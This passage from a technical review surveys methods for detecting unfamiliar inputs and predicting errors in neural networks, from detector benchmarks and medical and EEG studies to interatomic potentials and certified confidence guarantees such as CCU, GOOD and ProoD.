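On the synthetic records, every method that selected by epistemic uncertainty did worse than random selection, partly because some of these models are poor classifiers whatever examples they get. DUQ's average accuracy of 0.202 on the letters suggests that it failed to train. But DDU's accuracy on the synthetic records rose from 0.693 to 0.839 when it selected by total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, so most of its shortfall came from choosing unhelpful examples. An unusual record may be far from any decision boundary, whereas Hofman and colleagues suggest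 that ambiguous examples lie near the boundaries, where a label is most useful.

Mukhoti and colleagues found the reverse, but their pool consisted almost entirely of ambiguous digits. Which uncertainty to use depends on how much of the pool is inherently ambiguous.

The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are better. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, the ensembles matched the single network with margin sampling, because they are better classifiers. Among the methods in the table, DUQ came closest to the ensembles, and it uses only one network.

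Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need one method for every task, and DDU for those limited to a single network. The DDU recommendation suits small datasets like CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, users who expect near-OOD inputs would do better with the Laplace approximation or even temperature scaling.

### How the best detector changes with distance

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 post-hoc scores, half computed from the network's outputs and half from its features. Their two main architectures were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The familiar datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained VGG-13 five times in each of three ways, which differ in the training objective and in how the network learns to estimate its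 confidence.

They also measured how far each unfamiliar dataset was from the familiar one, instead of relying on convention. They computed features with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and calculated four distances between the datasets. A clustering algorithm then sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups. House numbers fell in the mid group for the CIFAR datasets and the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

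They measured performance with AUGRC, the chance that an input should be rejected but the detector accepts it, averaged over all thresholds. Lower values are better. For each combination of network, training method and dataset, they ranked the detectors and used statistical tests to find the group they could not distinguish from the best. The table lists the detectors that appeared most often in these groups. The first row covers a different task, flagging wrong answers on familiar images.

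| Inputs to flag | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on familiar images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares the direction of the feature vector with the class means, fDBD measures the distance from the features to the decision boundaries, and NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training examples. On VGG-13, scores based on the logits worked best for near-OOD images, but scores based on feature geometry did better as the images became more distant. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call this a shift from margin-based to geometry-aware detectors.

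The vision transformer did not show this shift. Its best detectors mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the patterns found in the training features. Kernel PCA, the residual score and ViM all do this, while pNML estimates how much the last layer's output could change if that layer were trained on the new input. The transformer had been pretrained and VGG-13 had not, so pretraining could explain the difference as well as architecture could.

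Some of these patterns disappear when images are divided into only two groups, near and far. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors then tied for best on far images, whereas with three groups, kernel PCA alone performed best on mid images, and the residual score and ViM performed best on far ones.

The Mahalanobis detector rarely reached the top group on these small datasets, even with normalized features. Normalization improved it in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer. On ImageNet, however, Mahalanobis++ was the best single detector in 34% of cases, more than any other detector, compared with 6% for the plain version.

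Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried removing the low-variance directions from the features before computing each score. On VGG-13, this improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons, as expected if those directions are mostly noise, but the detector still did not reach a top group. For the transformer, using a separate set of directions for each predicted class gave the largest gains, while using a single set for all classes helped only slightly.

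### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

Output-based scores do well on near OOD images even though the softmax formula has no term for distance from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers two explanations. The first is that training tends to place the decision boundaries where many unfamiliar inputs get low confidence. The second is that the layers of a deep network respond to patterns common in the training data, so an input without those patterns produces weak responses and ends up closer to the boundaries.

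Pearce and colleagues also examined cases where softmax confidence fails. They found that overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs was a larger cause than extreme features far beyond the training data. This is a partial defence of softmax against distance methods, because a distance computed on overlapping features fails too. The team also found that pretraining reduced the overlap, which fits the large gains that Fort and colleagues reported in the same year.

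The defence is weaker where the features are separate but the softmax output does not reflect the difference, as with DDU's improvement on house numbers and the VGG-13 results for distant images.

### Choosing a detector from the network's geometry

If the best detector depends on the network, measuring the network might reveal which detector to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of neural collapse for this purpose. For every pair of trained networks, they compared the difference in these measurements with the difference in detector rankings. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the four training set-ups and was highest for the transformer. It remained significant in all four after they controlled for accuracy on familiar images, and in three after they also controlled for the training dataset.

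The model that shortlists detectors was trained on VGG-13 networks and then applied to ResNet-18 networks. It returned a shortlist of about eight detectors for each network. Regret is the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22. The table compares these shortlists with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice, and with random shortlists of the same length.

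| Inputs | Always CTM | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near OOD | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid OOD | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far OOD | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's figure of 55–80% compares the predicted shortlists with CTM. But a list of eight detectors is more likely to include a good one than a single pick is, and even a random list cuts regret by 30% to 61%. A comparison with random lists gives a fairer estimate of what the measurements contribute. They reduced regret by about 36% on near and mid images and by 65% on far ones.

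The predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks. The measurements would therefore help little with large pretrained transformers, which are now a common choice.

### Medical images and brain recordings

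Krumpl and colleagues point out that detectors that do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images. They suspect that researchers have, in effect, adapted many methods to the standard benchmarks. Two studies from 2026 show that results for Mahalanobis distance can vary widely outside those benchmarks.

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the good result in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. Their system labels each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy, one of several known kinds of damage, or unknown. They fine-tuned DINOv2 and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each pixel's normalized features to the mean of its predicted class. To test the system on unknown findings, they excluded apoptosis (the death of single cells) and staining or processing faults from training.

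The system labelled 0.11% of the unknown abnormal pixels as healthy with the Mahalanobis distance, 20.7% with energy (the next best score) and 30.1% with softmax confidence. Averaged over all kinds of damage, known and unknown, the miss rate was 0.16% with the Mahalanobis distance and between 2.4% and 4.4% with the other scores. Pretraining and fine-tuning on many kinds of damage probably gave the network unusually good features for this task.

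With one threshold for all classes, the system flagged 28.1% of the known damage as unknown, because some kinds of damage vary much more than healthy tissue. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced this to 3.6%, but raised the share of unknown findings misclassified as known damage from 0.7% to 10.5%. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a safety check, since a pathologist would still look at those areas.

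The results for brain recordings were mixed. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to tell normal from abnormal EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They altered the test recordings to imitate equipment or processing errors. These alterations are covariate shifts, since the patients and diagnoses stay the same. The table gives AUROCs at severe levels of each alteration. SITN, a generative method that Bomatter, Gouk and a colleague developed earlier, learns to turn recordings into random noise and flags a recording if the resulting noise looks wrong.

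| Alteration | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.989 |
| Channels in random order | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Slow waves removed | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.990 |

The Mahalanobis detector did better than the output-based scores on most alterations, but it scored recordings without slow waves as *more* typical than the originals. On a second dataset, from dementia patients and healthy people, its AUROC ranged from 0.925 for a different reference electrode to 0.153 for missing slow waves. Reversing the score would turn 0.153 into 0.847, but a user couldn't know in advance when to reverse it. One possible cause of the low AUROC is the problem that Müller and Hein found in image networks.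 Removing slow waves weakens the signal, and a weak signal may produce short feature vectors that lie close to the class means.

SITN's success fits Li and colleagues' view that a classifier's features are the wrong basis for detection. The classifier only had to separate normal from abnormal EEGs, so its features needed to carry little information about the sampling rate or the missing frequencies. Modelling the recordings themselves avoided this loss of information, but the generative model's density alone was a poor detection score, as it is on images. Recordings at the wrong sampling rate look smoother, and the model gave them a higher density than the originals, which resulted in an AUROC of 0.143.

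### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones. Hofman and colleagues, for example, cut the larger set to the size of the smaller. In real use, unfamiliar inputs may be rare, and then most flags can be false alarms even with a good detector.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of the 2,075 flags, or 4.6%, are right. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 83% of the same detector's flags would be right.

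AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so the problem doesn't show up in it. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96, well above that of any method in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet results.

Setting a stricter threshold for flagging inputs makes a larger share of flags correct, but it also lets more unfamiliar inputs through. In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis++ missed about 35% of unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, it would correctly flag about 65 and wrongly flag 495, so about 12% of its flags would be right. To catch 95 of the 100 and have half its flags be right, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1%.

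Some specialised systems reach that level. Graf and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 0.35% of healthy pixels. If 1% of the tissue were abnormal and the system caught nearly all of it, about 74% of the flagged pixels would be abnormal. On slides from untreated mice, most of the false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or covered only a fraction of a cell nucleus. The researchers expect that a simple filter could remove most of these.

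## Whether distance from the data predicts mistakes

Spotting unfamiliar inputs and spotting wrong answers are different jobs. A network that tells cats from dogs can produce all four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a fluffy cat, labelled "dog" |
| Unfamiliar input | An overexposed photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | A photograph of an aeroplane, labelled "dog" |

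Novelty detection flags unfamiliar inputs, whereas error detection flags inputs the network gets wrong. Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs. It gets 5% of the 900 familiar ones wrong and 30% of the 100 unfamiliar ones, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 mistakes. A perfect novelty detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar inputs, which removes 30 mistakes and 70 right answers and raises accuracy from 92.5% to 95%. A perfect error detector that also rejects 100 inputs removes all 75 mistakes and only 25 right answers.

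The novelty detector does better if all the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, because the network then gets them all wrong. The detector removes 100 of the 145 mistakes and leaves the 45 on familiar inputs.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge safety monitors by the errors they catch. They used the known labels of the test sets to simulate a perfect novelty detector in 54 combinations of datasets and networks. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

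The 7% depends on how many of the test inputs are unfamiliar. One of their networks labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If 1% of 10,000 inputs belonged to new classes, the network would mislabel all 100 of those and about 624 of the rest, so a perfect novelty detector would catch about 14% of its errors.

Guérin and colleagues also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. These figures don't show when the images become unfamiliar, but an answer can be judged right or wrong as long as the picture is recognisable.

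How the detectors compared also depended on the task. Of the six detectors tested, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features of each class, caught the largest share of errors (75%) but did not stand out at novelty detection. Its share of errors caught rose to 77% when it drew the boxes using only the training images that the network labels correctly.

### Postels and colleagues' tests on drifting inputs

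*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) directly tests error detection for methods that use a single network with fixed weights. It classifies these methods by how training keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones and by how the features are turned into an uncertainty score. To keep inputs apart, distance-aware methods tie distances between features to distances between inputs, while others make the features keep more information about the input.

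| Training | Class centroids | Gaussian process | Gaussian density | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-aware | DCS, DUQ | SNGP, DUE | DDU | – |
| Informative features | – | – | DCU, MIR | PostNet, invertible networks |

DCS is a forerunner of DUQ. DCU uses contrastive training, and MIR adds a second network that reconstructs the input from the features. Invertible networks have only reversible layers before the final classification, so they can't lose information before that step.

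Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and tested them on distorted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. For the CARLA test, they trained on midday scenes, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon and added rain.

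The table gives AUROCs for error detection, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The paper calls this calibration, although AUROC does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

| Method | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, distorted | Cityscapes, distorted | CARLA |
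|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |

SNGP did best among the single-network methods. It beat softmax entropy on three of the four tests and tied with it on CARLA. It took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.17 for dropout. The methods that score inputs by feature density were mostly no better than softmax entropy and often much worse. DDU's score of 0.467 on CARLA means that wrongly labelled pixels looked slightly more familiar than correctly labelled ones.

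Postels and colleagues explain that features contain a lot of information that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. A truck in a rare colour may have unusual features and still be easy to recognise. An animal with typical features may lie on the boundary between cat and dog. SNGP avoids this problem because it derives its uncertainty from its predictions.

The DDU figures are weaker evidence than they look, because this test used DDU's density score for a task that its developers handled with softmax entropy. This version of DDU also detected novel inputs poorly, with an AUROC of 0.663 on house numbers, compared with 0.979 in Mukhoti and colleagues' paper.

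DCU was the best novelty detector on house numbers (AUROC 0.992) and CIFAR-100 (0.921), but it barely beat softmax entropy at detecting errors on distorted CIFAR-10 images.

Softmax entropy also failed in the darkest CARLA scenes. Every network labelled most of the sky as a building, and the ordinary softmax network was the most confident in that label.

Postels and colleagues then asked whether stronger regularization improves uncertainty estimates. They varied its strength in networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on rotated digits. They computed the rank correlation between regularization strength and error detection, which is 1 when the two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.96 for MIR, 0.61 for SNGP, −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ.

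They conclude that distance-aware regularization is only weakly linked to performance in both novelty and error detection, and suspect that straight-line distance between images is the wrong thing to preserve. For DUQ, however, stronger regularization was strongly linked to worse performance, and the best setting for its gradient penalty was zero. The experiment shows less about spectral normalization, because the distance bound applies only to residual blocks, and the digit networks were plain ones with three hidden layers.

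### What changed with larger datasets

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods, all but one of them on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, error detection got worse as distortion reduced accuracy, as Postels and colleagues' results would suggest, but on ImageNet it stayed almost constant even when accuracy fell below 25%. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's training images may cover enough of the range of natural pictures to prevent the decline. Drift therefore seems to be less of a threat to uncertainty estimates in general than the 2022 results implied.

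The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the 18 methods at detecting mildly distorted ImageNet images, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. Most other methods came within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the Mahalanobis detector on the same mild distortions, and its lead disappeared when they made the distortions one step stronger.

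PostNet, which relies on feature density, detected errors on ImageNet considerably better than the plain network. But PostNet was less accurate, and its advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy.

Mucsányi and colleagues warn against choosing a method based on its results on small images. For nine of their 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet.

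### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found a similar split between the two tasks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the unfamiliar inputs. The possible diagnoses were the same as in training, so the network could still classify these images correctly. The table gives AUROCs for four of their 16 scores on a ResNet-18.

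| Score | Skin, novelty | Skin, errors | Ultrasound, novelty | Ultrasound, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Energy | 0.485 | 0.636 | 0.576 | 0.698 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.702 | 0.571 | 0.627 | 0.505 |

Softmax confidence was no better than guessing at spotting rulers, and the Mahalanobis score was close to guessing at spotting wrong ultrasound diagnoses. On skin images, however, the two were nearly equal at detecting errors. The ultrasound figures are less certain because that test set had only about 55 familiar images. Anthony and Kamnitsas measured the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect, but report that it detected errors poorly at every layer.

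The researchers removed the rulers and annotations by hand from all 478 unfamiliar images, filling the gaps with pixels from the same picture, to see how these marks had affected the diagnoses. Some of the original images had produced very confident diagnoses, probably because the ruler or annotation resembled a pattern the network had learned to associate with a disease. The network's confidence is therefore a poor guide here to whether an image is unfamiliar.

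The edited images also reveal a weakness in Guérin and colleagues' criterion. Some diagnoses were right only while the ruler or annotation was present, and could easily become wrong at a hospital with different rulers. A novelty detector would have been right to reject them, but under this criterion, accepting them counts as correct for an error detector.

### Where distance does track error

Distance is more likely to predict mistakes in regression than in classification, because regression targets often vary smoothly. Suppose a model is exactly right at a training point, and both the true value and the prediction change by at most 2 for each unit of distance. At distance 0.1 from that point, each has changed by at most 0.2, so the error is at most 0.4. At distance 0.5, the error is at most 2. Class labels give no such limit, because they jump between values at a boundary. Even in regression,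 distance only limits how large the error can be, so the model may still be accurate far from its data.

Most of the recent evidence comes from interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. They replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations, which researchers can still run to measure the networks' errors.

Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, group the training features of each chemical element into clusters. An atom's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster divided by a cutoff, so a score of 1 marks the edge of the training data. The table gives the rank correlation between each score, averaged over neighbouring atoms, and the force error. The networks were trained on part of the OMat24 dataset, and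 SMAX is a different dataset.

| Score | Held-out OMat24 | SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.327 | 0.590 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen features | 0.497 | 0.617 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.688 | 0.803 |

Distance tracked error, but the ensemble tracked it better on both datasets. The ensemble takes three times the computation, whereas the distance score adds at most about 6% and so can run at every step of a simulation.

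The last hidden layer was the weakest source of features because it depends on just 17 values, so different arrangements of atoms can look the same. Another set of features was again better at detecting errors but worse at detecting novelty. Its correlations, 0.506 and 0.654, were slightly better than those of the chosen features, but the score based on it failed to flag atoms being pulled apart, because their features shrank towards zero, which lay inside the training data.

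The score is more useful when inputs are far from the training data. On SMAX, a larger model trained on OMat24 had an average force error of 0.123 electronvolts per ångström for atoms inside the cutoff and 8.4 for those outside it, although a few extreme arrangements raised the second figure. In a test on materials close to the training data, rejecting the 20% of structures beyond the cutoff reduced the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom.

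How well distance predicts mistakes also depends on the quantity the model predicts. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, tested nine models on 7,599 structures that mix many elements. They measured distance using a description of each atom's surroundings, not the networks' features. Distance had a rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.50 with force errors and 0.31 to 0.42 with stress errors, but only −0.12 to 0.11 with energy errors. They point out that a model can get a structure's energy right and still misjudge how that energy changes when atoms move.

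This may explain the weaker results in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, where Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) predicted energy errors. On familiar kinds of structure, the average distance to the nearest training features had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.26 with the error. A small network trained to predict the variance reached 0.45 to 0.63, and an ensemble of last layers on one shared network reached 0.41 to 0.64. The gap is large, though Schmid and colleagues did not set out to rank the methods.

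Ensembles of last layers failed at novelty detection in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark but did well here, probably because their training rewarded them for disagreeing more where the error was larger.

Schmid and colleagues also tested unfamiliar structures, in which a molecule sticks to a surface. The distance score correlated negatively with the error on three of seven datasets with the smaller model and training set, and on only one with the larger model and training set. It performed close to chance at flagging structures that the model had settled into the wrong shape. A molecule that has slid to the wrong place on the surface still has much the same nearest neighbours among the training features.

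Distance also doesn't account for direction. Du and colleagues compared pairs of atoms that were closer together than usual with pairs that were further apart than usual by the same amount. Errors in the predicted forces were 1.8 to 1.95 times as large for the compressed pairs, because forces change much faster when atoms are squeezed together than when they are pulled apart.

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a kernel density estimate of the training data to measure distance for models of other material properties. They found that materials far from the data tended to have larger errors and less reliable error bars. The less reliable error bars are a reason to check distance even when a model reports its own uncertainty. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty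 Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to 33 properties, with one cutoff for accuracy and another for the error bars.

Engineers have used Gaussian processes in place of computationally demanding simulations since the early 2000s, but this provides little evidence about how well the method detects errors. According to Nemani and colleagues, engineers mostly use the variance to choose which simulation to run next and rarely check its quality, since new designs stay within fixed limits. Predicting when a battery or an engine will fail requires extrapolating to new conditions more often.

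### Combining distance with the network's output

The simplest way to combine distance and confidence in a classifier is to apply a threshold to each in turn. Anthony and Kamnitsas first rejected images with a high Mahalanobis distance, then those with low softmax confidence. Using softmax confidence alone had improved accuracy but kept most of the images with rulers or annotations. Using Mahalanobis distance alone had removed many of these images but sometimes left the remaining diagnoses less accurate than before any were rejected. With both thresholds, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer depended on a ruler or annotation.

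Using both thresholds rejects more inputs. If each threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and the two scores are unrelated, only about 90% of familiar inputs pass both. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose a perfect novelty detector rejects the 100 unfamiliar ones, and a confidence threshold then rejects 90 more, including 27 of the remaining 45 mistakes. Together they remove 57 of the 75 mistakes by rejecting 190 inputs. Rejecting the 190 least confident inputs might remove as many mistakes, unless the network is confident about its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. In that case the distance threshold is worth the extra rejections.

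Two scores are worth combining only if they carry different information. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the plain network's uncertainty on ImageNet. By contrast, when they used a standard formula to split the uncertainty of an ensemble or a similar method into epistemic and aleatoric parts, the two parts correlated at 0.78 or higher. They recommended pairing distance with softmax entropy, much as DDU pairs density with it, but did not test a combined score.

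Li and colleagues found that adding the distance and confidence scores together did not consistently improve novelty detection. Keeping them separate also helps show what to do about an uncertain input. A high distance suggests that the system needs new training data or an expert, while low confidence on a familiar input may only require a clearer picture.

In regression, a user can convert distance into an expected error by fitting a rising curve to held-out examples. Schmid and colleagues did this, but the predicted error sizes were often badly wrong on the new surface structures, even where the ranking was useful. Further training on examples from two of the hardest datasets brought the predicted errors closer to the actual ones and made every negative correlation positive.

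A model can also learn to predict the error from several measurements at once. Du and colleagues trained one on the chemistry and geometry around each atom. Its predictions of the force error were off by 29 millielectronvolts per ångström on average, compared with 42 for a model given only how tightly the atoms were squeezed and 72 for always guessing the same value. Lysogorskiy and colleagues caution that a learned error predictor must be tested separately outside its training data, since it may be as unreliable there as the model it checks.

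## What can be guaranteed far from the data and under attack

The results so far come from tests on chosen datasets, but a system in use will meet inputs that nobody tested. Certification in safety-critical fields usually combines tests with mathematical proof. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, explains that deep networks resist this because they link millions of intermediate values with no clear meaning. Researchers have still managed to prove guarantees of three kinds:

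- A far-limit guarantee means that the class probabilities approach equality as an input moves infinitely far from the data. It need not say how far is far enough.
- A region guarantee means that confidence stays below a stated level for every input in a stated region.
- A stability guarantee means that a small change to an input, even a deliberate one, can move its score only by a limited amount.

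None of these guarantees ensures that a detector will flag a photograph of a new class. For example, a detector that gives every input the same score is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish new classes from known ones.

### Mixing a classifier with two densities

Liu and colleagues' minimax rule mixes a model's prediction with equal class probabilities, but it doesn't provide the mixing weight q. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, had already built a classifier that estimates such a weight. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), works like this:

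1. Model the pixel values of familiar images with a density p_in, and those of a large, varied collection of other images with a density p_out. Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians.
2. Measure distances in units of the familiar images' spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does.
3. Keep every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest one in p_in.
4. Train the densities together with an ordinary classifier, whose probabilities are p_class, and combine them:

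p(y | x) = [p_class(y | x) p_in(x) + λ p_out(x) / M] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

M is the number of classes, and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The densities shift every class probability towards 1/M without changing which class is most probable, so they can't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The guarantee holds because p_out is wider than p_in. A wide Gaussian fades more slowly than a narrow one, so p_out eventually dominates in every direction, however confident the classifier is. Suppose inputs are single numbers, p_in and p_out are normal distributions centred at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and there are ten classes. Even if the classifier is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

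When each density is a single Gaussian and both have the same centre, no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/M once the distance from the centre is at least

(θ / √Δ) · √(2 ln[(M − 1)α / (λεβ)]), where Δ = θ²/σ² − 1

Here σ and θ are the widths of p_in and p_out, and α and β are their heights at the centre. In the example, confidence is below 11% at distances of 3.7 or more. Meinke and Hein's theorem covers many Gaussians and adds terms for the distances between their centres. The printed version omits the 2 under the square root, so it would give a distance of 2.6 in this example, where confidence can still be 22%. This error does not affect the limit.

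The bound is of little use for near OOD inputs. Suppose the inputs are CIFAR-sized images with 3,072 numbers, and p_out is again twice as wide as p_in. The bound then starts at about 75σ from the centre, while a typical familiar image is at about 55σ. A photograph of a new class with ordinary colours and contrast will probably be about as far from the centre as the familiar images, which is too close for the bound to apply.

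CCU also guarantees a ceiling on confidence throughout a ball of radius R around an input. Within the ball, p_in is at most what it would be at the input if its centres were R closer, and p_out is at least what it would be if its centres were R further away. Putting these bounds into the mixing formula gives the ceiling. In the one-dimensional example, the ceiling around an input at distance 6 is 10.3% for R = 1 but 70% for R = 2.

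Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of random noise. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay at or below 1.1 times the uniform level, and checked that the ball contained no training or test images. They then searched each ball for the input that other detectors rated as most familiar. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 1.000 on plain noise and 0.000 on these worst cases. A deep ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.000, while CCU's stayed at 1.000.

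The densities did not visibly improve the detection of unfamiliar real photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, CCU had an AUROC of 0.942. Outlier exposure, which trains on the same extra images without any densities, had 0.953, and an ordinary network had 0.873.

### Guarantees closer to the data

The same research group next looked for guarantees around real photographs. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) studies how confident the network can become when every pixel value may change by up to a fixed amount. CCU's guarantee is empty in this setting, even for noise, because its balls are stretched to fit the data, and a ball large enough to contain all the allowed changes is too large to give a useful upper limit on confidence.

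Their own method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every number in the network, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The limits at the last layer give an upper limit on the network's confidence. GOOD trains the network to reduce this upper limit on a collection of unfamiliar images.

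The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the AUROC after the worst allowed change to every unfamiliar image. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, GOOD's AUROC was 0.997 and its guaranteed AUROC was 0.981. The results were weaker with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. When the researchers lowered the ceiling on confidence for all the unfamiliar training images, the AUROC was only 0.700, against 0.843 for an ordinary network, and the guaranteed AUROC was 0.542. Exempting the hardest fifth of those images raised the AUROC to 0.856 but lowered the guaranteed value to 0.423. Some of the training images treated as unfamiliar showed objects from CIFAR-10's own classes, so lowering confidence on all of them also lowered the network's confidence on familiar images.

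GOOD's bounds are tight only for fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this with ProoD, a method that uses two models. A small five-layer network estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar, and a separate classifier of any design predicts the class. Only the small network needs interval bounds. The combined probability of each class is again q(x) times the classifier's probability plus (1 − q(x))/M. With M = 10 classes, if q can't exceed 0.3 anywhere in a region, confidence there can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37.

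ProoD also provides a guarantee far from the data by requiring all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. These weights multiply ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If those outputs keep growing as an input moves away from the data in a given direction, the network's score falls without limit and q tends to 0. The proof assumes this growth, which occurred in every case the researchers checked.

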